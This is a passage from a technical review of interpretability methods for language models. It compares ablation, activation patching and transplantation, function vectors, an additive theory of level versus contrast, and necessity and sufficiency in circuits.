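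Meng and colleagues then repeated the restorations with the MLPs at the subject's last token frozen in their noisy state. Clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the early states work through the MLPs in the layers between. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

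Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much this pattern depends on the noise by replacing the subject with a similar one instead, for example the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time. Adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out when they replaced the subject. Across different numbers of adjacent layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

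Both versions used the same donor activations and site. Only the receiving run differed, so the apparent location of a fact depends partly on how the researcher damaged that run. Noise concentrated the effect more in this comparison, but replacing tokens did so for some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

Results on IOI suggest a possible explanation. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. If the researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John", and the name movers shift their attention to match. If the researcher adds noise to the second "John" instead, their attention splits almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the full logit difference after the name change (a share of 1.04), but only 0.49 of it after the noise. Zhang and Nanda tentatively suggest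 that noise not only removes information but also disrupts the later heads that a restored activation has to act through.

Their other comparisons show how much the remaining choices matter:

- Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with almost every technique.
- Probability can miss components that work against the right answer. When the second name changed, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so a transplant could lower it by at most 0.03. One negative name mover went undetected for this reason, although the logit difference revealed it.
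- Restoring several MLP layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of restoring them separately. The joint result therefore describes the group and not any single layer.

Zhang and Nanda recommend using matched prompts rather than noise wherever possible, and measuring the logit difference rather than probability. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had not used noise much recently.

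### Function vectors

Transfer is a more demanding test of an activation than repair, and its best-known success is the function vector. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should continue with "slow". They looked for the activations that carry information about which task the examples show.

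They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer showed any consistent task, and transplanted the average outputs one head at a time. This identified the heads that did most to raise the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten best. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs,

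$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads. To use it, they added $v_t$ to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network.

The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, French translation and the past tense. It covers only questions that the model could answer after ten correct examples.

| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with vector | Llama 2 (70B) | Llama 2 (70B) with vector |
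|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. The effect dropped sharply when the researchers added the vector in late layers. A vector that only raised the scores of certain words should still work in late layers, so this one probably triggers computation in the layers that follow.

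This is good evidence that the moved vector carries a task, but it doesn't show that the model is normally in the same state when it performs the task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this with past tenses in a Qwen model and Spanish translation in a Llama model. They took the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with correct examples and transplanted it into a prompt with shuffled examples. Transplanting at every layer from the chosen one onward made the model choose the right answer on all 64 prompts. Transplanting at the chosen layer alone gave less than 2% of that gain.

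Function vectors at that layer gave 54% of the gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But they were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between the two states, and had almost no effect when scaled down to match it. Part of that size came from Shih and colleagues multiplying the vectors by 15 and 10, strengths they had chosen on separate prompts. Qwen also responded about as well to other structured vectors of the same size, including the function vector for a different task. An effective transplant can therefore put the network in a state it doesn't reach by itself, a problem that also affects ablation.

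The same paper gives a more convincing example of a model using a moved state. Shih and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves among eight states and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They edited the internal representation of that bit at one written state and left the text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited state on 80% and 91% of test items, compared with about 2% after equally complex edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the next state changed accordingly. The edit therefore gave the model a state to compute from, rather than just a different answer. An activation taken from a single real occurrence of the other state worked as well as the constructed edit.

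### A head can pass three tests and fail the fourth

A transplant may raise the score of the donor's answer without transferring the task, so researchers need controls. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) puts an activation back into its own run, which should change nothing, and transplants into a site that no later step uses. It also replaces the difference between donor and receiver with random vectors of the same magnitude. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors that follow the same rule with different words, and transplants into randomly chosen heads.

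Philip Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* applies such controls to attention heads that look important by other standards. Quirke studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, on five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The heads went through four tests:

- Necessity. Quirke set a head's output to zero at every token and looked for heads whose loss harmed one kind of question more than the others.
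- Decodability. A simple classifier tried to read the kind of question from the heads' outputs.
- Repair. After the ablation, Quirke restored the clean activations, either at the tokens of the prompt or at those of the answer.
- Transfer. Quirke moved activations from a prompt that asks for one operation into a matched prompt that asks for another, and checked whether the model's answer followed the donor's operation.

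Clock-time questions in Qwen looked like a promising case. Ablating the five leading heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on average, making it about 6.5 times less likely. The same ablation lowered it by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of question. The leading head, 0.0, had its effect mainly while the model processed the prompt. Restoring it there repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% at the answer.

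Quirke then moved this head's activations from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when both prompts involved the same operation. The scores of other candidates also rose, including those in an impossible format. The head had carried over something general about the donor prompt, and no evidence remained that it had carried over addition.

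Other heads failed in different ways:

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in the donor's answer after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
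| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 (controls moved comparably) |

Head 25.12 in Mistral shows the gap most clearly. Restoring its output repaired all the damage from ablation, but moving that output to another prompt had no effect. One possible reason is that zero ablation removes both the constant part of a head's output and the part that varies, and restoring the output brings both back. A swap between matched prompts moves only the part that differs. A head that matters mainly for its constant part would pass the first and third tests and fail the fourth.

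A failed transfer could also mean that the method is too weak to detect transferable states, so Quirke tried it on states known to be transferable. A function vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke also trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract, three times from different random starting points. In one of the three networks, a compact state carried the choice of operation, and editing that state overrode the prompt's instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control of the same size. The other two networks formed no such state, so they couldn't be used to test the method.

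Quirke acknowledges that these positive controls only partly support the method. Neither moved the output of an attention head in a large model against an explicit instruction, which is what the main experiment attempted. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 prompts per type, and didn't examine MLPs or larger models. Quirke concludes that some of the four kinds of evidence can be present without the others, and says the results don't rule out a transferable state.

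A follow-up on Qwen looked for such a state outside individual heads. In problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$, a classifier could easily read from the residual stream whether the model had to add or subtract. Adding the corresponding direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. That direction is therefore unlikely to have a large effect at that site, but the state could be elsewhere or spread over several layers.

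### Moving activations between checkpoints

Transplanting activations between checkpoints is a way to test what training changed. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced the method for a task in which a model reads what is in several boxes and then names the contents of one. Training Llama-7B further on arithmetic raised its accuracy on this task from 0.66 to 0.82. The 72 heads that perform the task in the original model reached at least 88% of the improved models' accuracy when the other heads were mean-ablated. Moving these heads' activations from an improved model into the original also raised the original's performance. Prakash and colleagues concluded that the extra training had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism.

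Such a hybrid can also behave unlike either of the models it combines. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared the base model Apertus, which scored 0.43, with its fine-tuned version, which scored −0.04 on the same measure. When the base model received the fine-tuned version's states at layer 12 for the tokens after a text, it scored −0.48. That change is nearly twice the difference between the two versions, so the result can't be read as the donor's contribution alone. A useful safeguard is to first move activations between checkpoints on an identical input, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does. Any effect of that move comes from crossing checkpoints, and the paper measures the other transplants relative to it.

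Transplantation is harder between separately trained models, whose activations can be very similar by a standard measure and still not be interchangeable. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, learned a linear translation from the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to those of one with 410 million. The translated vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the larger model's own, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 (1 would be identical). The larger model answered 8.8% of questions correctly by itself. Replacing its activations with the translated vectors reduced accuracy to 0.25%, or 0.8% after Zhang and Xin corrected the vectors' length. Putting the model's own activations back through the same code left accuracy at 8.8%, which rules out a fault in the replacement procedure.

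Even a successful transplant of activations doesn't show that a component's own weights contain the ability, because the component may matter for collecting or amplifying what earlier components computed, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching*. To find the source, they keep the input fixed and move a component's weights from a specialised model into its base model. For instruction following, they found that the likely source was components in early layers. Heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal, and later components turned it into a response.

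Dahiya and Blondin applied both operations to one head in each Pythia model. They chose the head whose mean ablation most weakened the fully trained model's preference for the right name. In the 160-million-parameter model this was head 8.9, which attends to the repeated name and lowers its score. At the low point early in training, when the model preferred the wrong name, the same head gave that name less than 1% of its attention.

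An activation graft puts the trained head's output into the early model on the same prompt. This raised the logit difference by 0.583 in the 160-million-parameter model and by 0.752 in the 410-million-parameter model. Grafting a control head with an output of similar size changed it by +0.013 and −0.351, respectively. A parameter transplant gives the early head its fully trained weights and lets it compute a new output from the input the early model supplies. This had a larger effect than the activation graft (see table).

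| Model | Early logit difference | After parameter transplant | Distance to trained model closed | Distance closed by eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| 410 million | −0.702 | +1.876 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | +0.984 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

By the same measure, the grafts closed about 13% and 20% of the distance in the two smaller models. Dahiya and Blondin don't rank the two methods against each other, because the graft tests whether the trained head's output is enough, while the transplant tests whether its learned weights are. They also checked whether the early head already produced the right output but too weakly. Multiplying its output by 16 moved the 160-million-parameter model only from −0.753 to −0.535, so training had changed what the head computes, not just the strength of its output.

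Mean ablation of the same head in the fully trained models lowered the logit difference by 2.66 in the 160-million-parameter model and 1.76 in the 410-million-parameter one, about 4.6 and 2.3 times the grafts' effects. Some of the gap may come from selection, since Dahiya and Blondin picked the head with the largest ablation effect. The ablation also removed the head from a model that had learned to work with it, whereas the graft added the head's output to a model that had not.

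## Removing a level and swapping a contrast

In the Pythia experiments, ablating a head had a larger effect than grafting its output into an earlier checkpoint, and in Quirke's experiments a head could pass the ablation test and fail the transfer test. Such results would occur even if the experiments were sound and the rest of the network didn't react to the change. In a network that only adds up its components' contributions, they would occur because removing a contribution changes the total by a different amount than replacing it with the contribution from another prompt.

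Abdallah Khemais derives this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, for an idealised network that chooses between two answers. Its score on a prompt $x$ is

$$s(x) = c + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x),$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the activation of component $i$, simplified to a single number, $\beta_i$ is a fixed weight that converts it into units of the score, and $c$ is a constant. The network gives one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. (Khemais also allows for a part of the score that varies with the prompt but that nobody intervenes on. A constant is enough here.) Changing one activation leaves all the others as they were, so no component can compensate for another. The formula also treats every activation value alike, so there are no unnatural states.

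Let $x_B$ be the receiver and $x_A$ the donor. If a researcher replaces $\alpha_i(x_B)$ with some value $v$, the other terms stay the same, and the receiver's score changes by

$$\beta_i\big(v - \alpha_i(x_B)\big).$$

Zero ablation sets $v = 0$ and transplantation sets $v = \alpha_i(x_A)$, which gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero ablation:}\quad & -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)\\
\text{transplantation:}\quad & \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big).
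\end{aligned}
$$

Zero ablation removes the component's level on the receiver, while transplantation adds the contrast between its levels on the two prompts. Either quantity can be large when the other is zero. A component can have the same high level on both prompts and therefore no contrast, or a level of zero on the receiver and a large contrast.

The contrast is a difference between two levels, so in this network two zero ablations are enough to predict a transplant's effect. It equals the effect of zeroing the component on the receiver minus the effect of zeroing it on the donor. The transplant's effect isn't enough to predict the two ablation effects, because raising the component's activation by the same amount on both prompts would change both ablation effects but not the transplant's.

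Restoring a component's own activation after zeroing it adds $\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$ to the score, so a repair also measures the level. This may be why Mistral's head 25.12 passed the repair test but failed the transfer test.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Khemais constructs a case in which every transplant changes the answer and no single ablation does. The version here has three components, all with $\beta_i = 1$:

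| | Receiver | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three components | −0.5 | +1 |
| Constant | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Score | −1 | +3.5 |

Transplanting one component replaces its contribution of −0.5 with +1, which raises the receiver's score from −1 to +0.5 and flips the answer. Zeroing that component only removes the −0.5, so the receiver's score rises to −0.5 and the answer stays the same. Zeroing one component on the donor lowers the score from 3.5 to 2.5, which doesn't flip the answer. Someone who ablated the components one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although zeroing all three flips the receiver's answer.

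The three components are redundant. Transplanting an activation into any one of them can supply enough contrast to change the answer, but when one is ablated, the other two are enough to maintain it. Those two work as they did before the ablation, although the result looks like self-repair because the behaviour survives the loss of a component that seemed powerful.

Khemais also uses redundancy to explain why some transplants overshoot, meaning that they restore more than the whole difference between donor and receiver. The formula doesn't support this explanation. In the example, each transplant restores 1.5 of a difference of 4.5, or one third, and with more identical components the share would be smaller. In an additive network, one component can restore more than the whole difference only if the rest of the network has a contrast in the opposite direction.

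### Necessary but not sufficient

The opposite case takes two components, again with $\beta_i = 1$:

| | Receiver | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Component 2 | 0 | +3 |
| Constant | +1 | +1 |
| Score | −1 | +2 |

Zeroing component 1 raises the receiver's score from −1 to +1 and flips the answer. Transplanting it changes nothing, because the donor's value is the same. Zeroing component 2 has no effect, but transplanting it raises the receiver's score to +2 and flips the answer. A researcher who used only ablation would report component 1 as the important one, while one who used only transplantation would report component 2.

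The ablation result also depends on the prompt. On the donor prompt, zeroing component 2 lowers the score from +2 to −1 and flips the answer, while zeroing component 1 raises it to +4 and leaves the answer unchanged. People often ablate on the clean prompt but denoise into the corrupted one, so their two experiments differ in the prompt as well as the operation.

Heimersheim and Nanda warned that transplants can miss components like Component 1. A transplant between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" would miss a component that registers that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country. The model may still need that component to answer "Germany".

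### Every replacement as a dose

Zeroing and transplanting are two choices of $v$ among many. Ahmad and colleagues place all of them on one scale, which they call the dose. With $m$ for the midpoint between the component's activations on the two prompts and $\Delta$ for the contrast,

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\alpha_i(x_A) + \alpha_i(x_B)\big), \qquad \Delta = \alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B), \qquad \lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

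The component keeps the receiver's own activation at $\lambda = 1$, gets the midpoint of the receiver's and donor's activations at $\lambda = 0$, and gets the donor's activation at $\lambda = -1$. The replacement moves the activation a fraction $k = (1 - \lambda)/2$ of the way from receiver to donor, so in the additive network the score changes by $k\,\beta_i\Delta$.

Replacing the activation with its mean over the two prompts therefore moves the score exactly half as far as a full swap. In the example with three components, it raises the receiver's score from −1 to −0.25 and leaves the answer unchanged. This halving happens even when nothing else in the network reacts, so a mean ablation with half the effect of a transplant is not evidence that other components compensated.

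| Replacement | Dose $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Activation from the matched donor | −1 |
| Mean of the two prompts | 0 |
| Zero | $2m/\Delta$ |
| Mean $\bar a$ over a dataset | $2(m - \bar a)/\Delta$, which averages 0 if the two kinds of prompt are equally common |
| Activation from a random prompt of either kind | near +1 or near −1, with equal chance |

The researcher knows the dose in advance only with the first two. Zero ablation amounts to $\lambda = 1/3$ in the three-component example. In the other example, zero-ablating component 2 amounts to $\lambda = 1$ on the receiver, which changes nothing, and to a full swap on the donor.

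Since the formula divides by the contrast, the dose becomes very large when the two prompts produce similar activations. Suppose a component's activation is −2 on the receiver and −1.9 on the donor. The midpoint is −1.95 and the contrast is 0.1, so zero ablation has a dose of −39 and moves the score 20 times as far as a transplant. The dose is undefined for component 1, whose contrast is zero.

Doses well outside the range from −1 to 1 also occur in practice. Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged whether statements were true, and intervened on the one or two neurons in each that accounted for most of the verdict. Replacing a neuron's activation with the dataset mean gave doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value for some pairs of prompts. They also calculated the dose from mean ablation for two of the IOI name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 9.6 and 9.9. The median dose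 was almost exactly 0 for both, but the mean lay outside the range between the pair's own two activations in 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. Mean ablation is therefore comparable across these two heads on average, but not on individual prompts.

Within that range, the contributions of later components, including many that counteract the neurons' signal, changed roughly linearly with the dose. Beyond a full swap, they usually levelled off. The additive formula therefore works better for moderate doses than for extreme ones.

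### Tests on small trained networks

To see whether trained networks behave like the idealised one, Khemais trained five small four-layer transformers on a lookup task. The network reads three key-value pairs, then a marker and one more symbol. In a plain prompt, the marker indicates that this symbol is a key, and the network should give its value. In a coded prompt, a different marker indicates that the key is in code, and the network has to undo a fixed substitution before looking up the value. A plain prompt and a coded prompt can therefore have the same right answer, reached by different routes. The score compares the answer from reading the symbol plainly with the answer from decoding it. These transformers don't rescale the residual stream before the output, so the score is a linear function of the final stream.

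For the ablation, Khemais estimated the few directions in which a component's activations differed between plain and coded prompts, and removed only those directions from its weights instead of zeroing the whole component.

In another network trained on this task, transplanting the activation of the first-layer MLP alone was enough to switch the route. Over 20 pairs of prompts, the transplant restored a median of 1.043 of the difference and flipped the answer in 85% of the pairs. After Khemais ablated the same MLP, the network still answered 57% of receiver prompts correctly. Almost all its errors came from reading a coded symbol as if it were plain, so the ablation had damaged the decoding step and left the lookup intact.

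The two methods gave clearly different estimates of how much this component matters, as the theory allows. But this is weak support for the formula, because almost any theory that separates the two operations would also allow such a difference. A stricter test would be to predict the 57% from the component's measured levels.

The effect of a level is clearer in another of the networks. Suppose an ablation removes the entire contrast between a plain and a coded prompt. Both prompts then get the same score, and the network takes the same route for both. If the removed components' contributions on the two prompts cancel out, the new score is the average of the two original scores. Otherwise, the score shifts from that average by the average contribution removed. A transplant can't reveal this shift because it measures only the contrast.

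In this network, ablating one head made the model treat 93% of plain prompts as coded, while it still answered 96% of coded prompts correctly. Ablating the same head together with its layer's MLP had the opposite effect, making the model treat 98% of coded prompts as plain. The second ablation removed an average contribution of 6.3 logits, which is enough to change the route the network takes because the average of the two original scores was only 4.2 logits from zero.

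Khemais also checked how well the additive formula predicts a network's answers after an ablation. The interaction for each combination of components was the largest gap, in logits, between the formula's predicted score and the ablated network's score. In the first 14 combinations, the predictions were good when this gap was below 6.78 and poor when it was above 9.95, with no cases in between, so a threshold in that range seemed usable for deciding when to trust the formula.

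Khemais then fixed the rule and applied it to all 39 possible combinations in the five networks, 25 of which were new. The rule failed on nine, six of them new, and seven combinations fell inside the range that had been empty. Three of the original 14 crossed the threshold when Khemais remeasured them on new prompts. Khemais withdrew the threshold and kept a weaker claim, that predictions get worse as the interaction grows. The rank correlation was −0.83 across the 39 combinations, and −0.90 across 15 combinations in a smaller network trained on a second task. Some such correlation is expected, however, because both measures compare the formula's predictions with the behaviour of the same ablated network.

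### A test on a pretrained model

The small networks learned a task that Khemais designed for the theory. In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais tested an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the IOI task. For each of five pairs of names, Khemais used a search to pick the six attention heads or MLPs whose joint transplant best moved the receiver's score towards the donor's. Khemais then set the same six to zero on the donor prompt and compared the sizes of the two effects.

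| Names | Share restored by transplant | Gap between the two effects | Difference left after zeroing, additive prediction | Difference left after zeroing, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 | 0.245 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.037 | 0.224 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.000 | 0.761 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.327 | 0.396 |

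The gap ranged from 0.224 to 0.852, so the two effects never matched. In an additive network, such a gap would come from the components' combined level on the receiver, which the transplant removes and an ablation on the donor doesn't measure. But Khemais didn't derive how large the gap should be, and describes the results on this model as mixed. The comparison also changes both the prompt and the operation.

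The additive formula does make a prediction about another of Khemais's measurements, shown in the last two columns. If transplanting six components restores the whole difference between the prompts, those components carry all of the contrast, so setting them to zero on both prompts should leave the two scores equal. More generally, if the transplant restores a share $r$ of the difference, zeroing should leave a share $1 - r$.

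The prediction is close for Lucy and Sam but far off for Anna and Mike, where the transplant restored the whole difference and zeroing still left 76% of it. For the other three pairs, 17 to 25% remained after zeroing, while the formula predicts less than 4%. The prediction would hold if the later layers processed these components' outputs linearly, so the gap between the predicted and measured values must come from nonlinear processing. The distinction between level and contrast therefore explains only part of this model's results, and five pairs of names from one task are too few to estimate how large that part usually is.

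### What the additive model leaves out

Ablating a head in a real transformer also changes what later components compute, but the additive formula holds their outputs fixed. Khemais measured the resulting errors in the small networks for the 18 combinations of components that spanned more than one layer. The median total error was 0.30 logits. The errors from ablating each layer separately had a median sum of 0.31, and the error that arose only from ablating several layers together had a median of 0.59. These two parts often partly cancelled, so a small total error doesn't mean that the components acted independently.

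The formula also gives each component a fixed weight, whatever the rest of the network is doing. Moving the donor's activation into the receiver (denoising) therefore raises the receiver's score by exactly as much as the reverse swap (noising) lowers the donor's. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that this symmetry holds when the later layers are linear, or when the component's effect and the effect of everything that bypasses it add up. Otherwise the effects of the two swaps can differ in size, by an amount that depends on how much the activations change and how sharply the later layers curve.

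Reducing a component to one number also simplifies its output. A head writes a vector, which may have a high level in one direction and a large contrast in another. Ablation and transplantation can therefore give the head similar scores while measuring different parts of its output.

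## Necessity, sufficiency and dependence on the rest of the network

In a real network, unlike an additive one, a component's effect depends on what the other components are doing. This complicates the common claim that ablation shows a component is necessary, while transplantation shows it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use these terms more narrowly. They say that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

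A claim of necessity or sufficiency is incomplete until the researcher specifies the prompts, the inserted value, and the background, meaning the state of the rest of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" if both words are present there. Suppose the corrupted prompt is two random words. Noising the head in the clean run breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. Denoising it doesn't restore the completion, because "Peace" is still missing, so the head is not sufficient.

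If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", denoising the head supplies the only missing information and restores "Prize", so the same head with the same clean activation is now sufficient. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Peace", the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so noising it changes nothing and it no longer looks necessary.

### Two current definitions

Recent papers differ in what they measure as necessity and sufficiency. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) measures necessity by noising and sufficiency by denoising. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) measures necessity by mean ablation and sufficiency by a swap between matched prompts.

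Yao and colleagues studied how Pythia models make a verb agree with its subject. After "The key to the cabinet" the model should continue with "is", and after "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Their score $G$ is the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are", averaged over many such pairs. If the researcher intervenes on the run with "key",

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{key}} - G_{\text{mean-ablated}}}{G_{\text{key}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{key}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{key}} - G_{\text{keys}}}.$$

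In the experiment, plural sentences serve as the "key" as often as singular ones, and the sign of the score changes accordingly. In the model with 1 billion parameters, a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. The attention head alone (13.7) was 67% necessary and 68% sufficient.

The head's necessity and sufficiency scores are close because it acts almost additively here. Half the sentences are singular, so the mean activation lies near the midpoint between the activations for "key" and "keys". If the head acts additively, replacing its activation with the mean should have about half the effect of a swap. The measured changes were 2.33 for the mean and 4.73 for the swap. The untouched scores were +3.48 and −3.48, so the necessity formula divides by 3.48 and the sufficiency formula divides by the difference between them, 6.96. Because the change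 and the divisor are both about half as large for necessity, the two percentages are nearly equal. A high score on both is therefore weaker evidence than two independent tests would provide.

The swap also tests both of Heimersheim and Nanda's properties. The model shows the behaviour on both sentences, so inserting the plural activation breaks the preference for "is" and produces the preference for "are" in the same run.

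### AND gates and OR gates

Noising and denoising can give opposite results when components combine nonadditively. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third. In the table, 1 means that a component has its clean activation or that the model shows the behaviour.

| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
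| Noising B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a behaviour depends on two components through an AND gate, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing, so a researcher who used only denoising would miss both. With an OR gate, denoising either component restores the behaviour, but noising only one does no damage, so a researcher who used only noising would miss both.

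Noising A and denoising B put the gate in the same state, with A at 0 and B at 1. The researcher compares this state with the clean run when noising and with the corrupted run when denoising.

In transformers, an AND gate can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR gate when one head can take over from another. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs each contribute a separate amount. Chen and colleagues search for a circuit once with noising and once with denoising, then sort the connections by which search found them. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict, because an ADDER connection that narrowly misses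 the cutoff in one search is misclassified as belonging to an AND or OR gate.

Most automatic searches for circuits use noising, which affects what they leave out. A circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to reproduce the behaviour, so a search that favours small circuits will drop the others. If someone later removes that circuit from the model to switch the behaviour off, the dropped inputs may still produce the behaviour.

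### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers call the OR-gate case overdetermination. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks arrive at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. By this test the breaking depends on neither throw, although it seems wrong to say that neither rock broke the bottle.

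Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers also run into this problem when they ablate components one at a time. Suppose two neurons feed a third, and either one alone can bring the third close to its maximum activity. Ablating only one of the two then barely changes the third neuron's activity.

In pre-emption, a related case, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. Mueller regards backup heads as an example of pre-emption. A researcher can look for backups by ablating the known heads and testing the rest again. Overdetermination is harder to find, because no single ablation shows where to look and the number of possible combinations is enormous.

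Mueller recommends ablating a component where it is active, injecting its activation where it is not, and counting the component as a cause if either test has the expected effect. The injection tests whether the component can produce the effect when no other component is already producing it. When Mueller wrote, nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where two or more active components are each enough to produce the same effect. The effects of similar components usually add up, so ablating one of them still makes a measurable difference.

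### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl's work on causation turns the two words into probabilities, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define for a cause $X$ and an outcome $Y$ that are each either true or false:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{PN} &= P(Y \text{ would be false if } X \text{ were false} \mid X \text{ and } Y \text{ are true})\\
\text{PS} &= P(Y \text{ would be true if } X \text{ were true} \mid X \text{ and } Y \text{ are false}).
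\end{aligned}
$$

The probability of necessity, PN, concerns cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred, while the probability of sufficiency, PS, concerns cases where neither did. Neither determines the other. A further quantity, PNS, is the probability that $Y$ would follow $X$ both ways, being true with it and false without it. Tian and Pearl relate all three:

$$\text{PNS} = P(X \text{ and } Y \text{ true})\,\text{PN} + P(X \text{ and } Y \text{ false})\,\text{PS}.$$

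To apply this to a network, let $X$ mean that a component has its clean activation and $Y$ that the model gives the right answer. Suppose the model is right on 100 clean prompts and wrong on 100 corrupted ones. If noising the component makes the model wrong on 30 of the clean prompts, and denoising it makes the model right on 80 of the corrupted ones, then PN is 0.3, PS is 0.8 and PNS is 0.55.

In all 110 of those runs, the answer is right with the clean activation and wrong with the corrupted one. Successful noising and successful denoising therefore show the same kind of dependence and differ only in whether the background is clean or corrupted.

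Tian and Pearl needed these definitions because nobody can observe the same person both with and without an exposure. Without further assumptions, population data only set limits on PN. If nothing else explains the difference between exposed and unexposed people, PN is at least $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR$ is the disease rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. PN is therefore above one half whenever exposure more than doubles the risk, a threshold courts have often used. A researcher studying a network can run the same prompt with and without an intervention, and so can estimate PN by counting.

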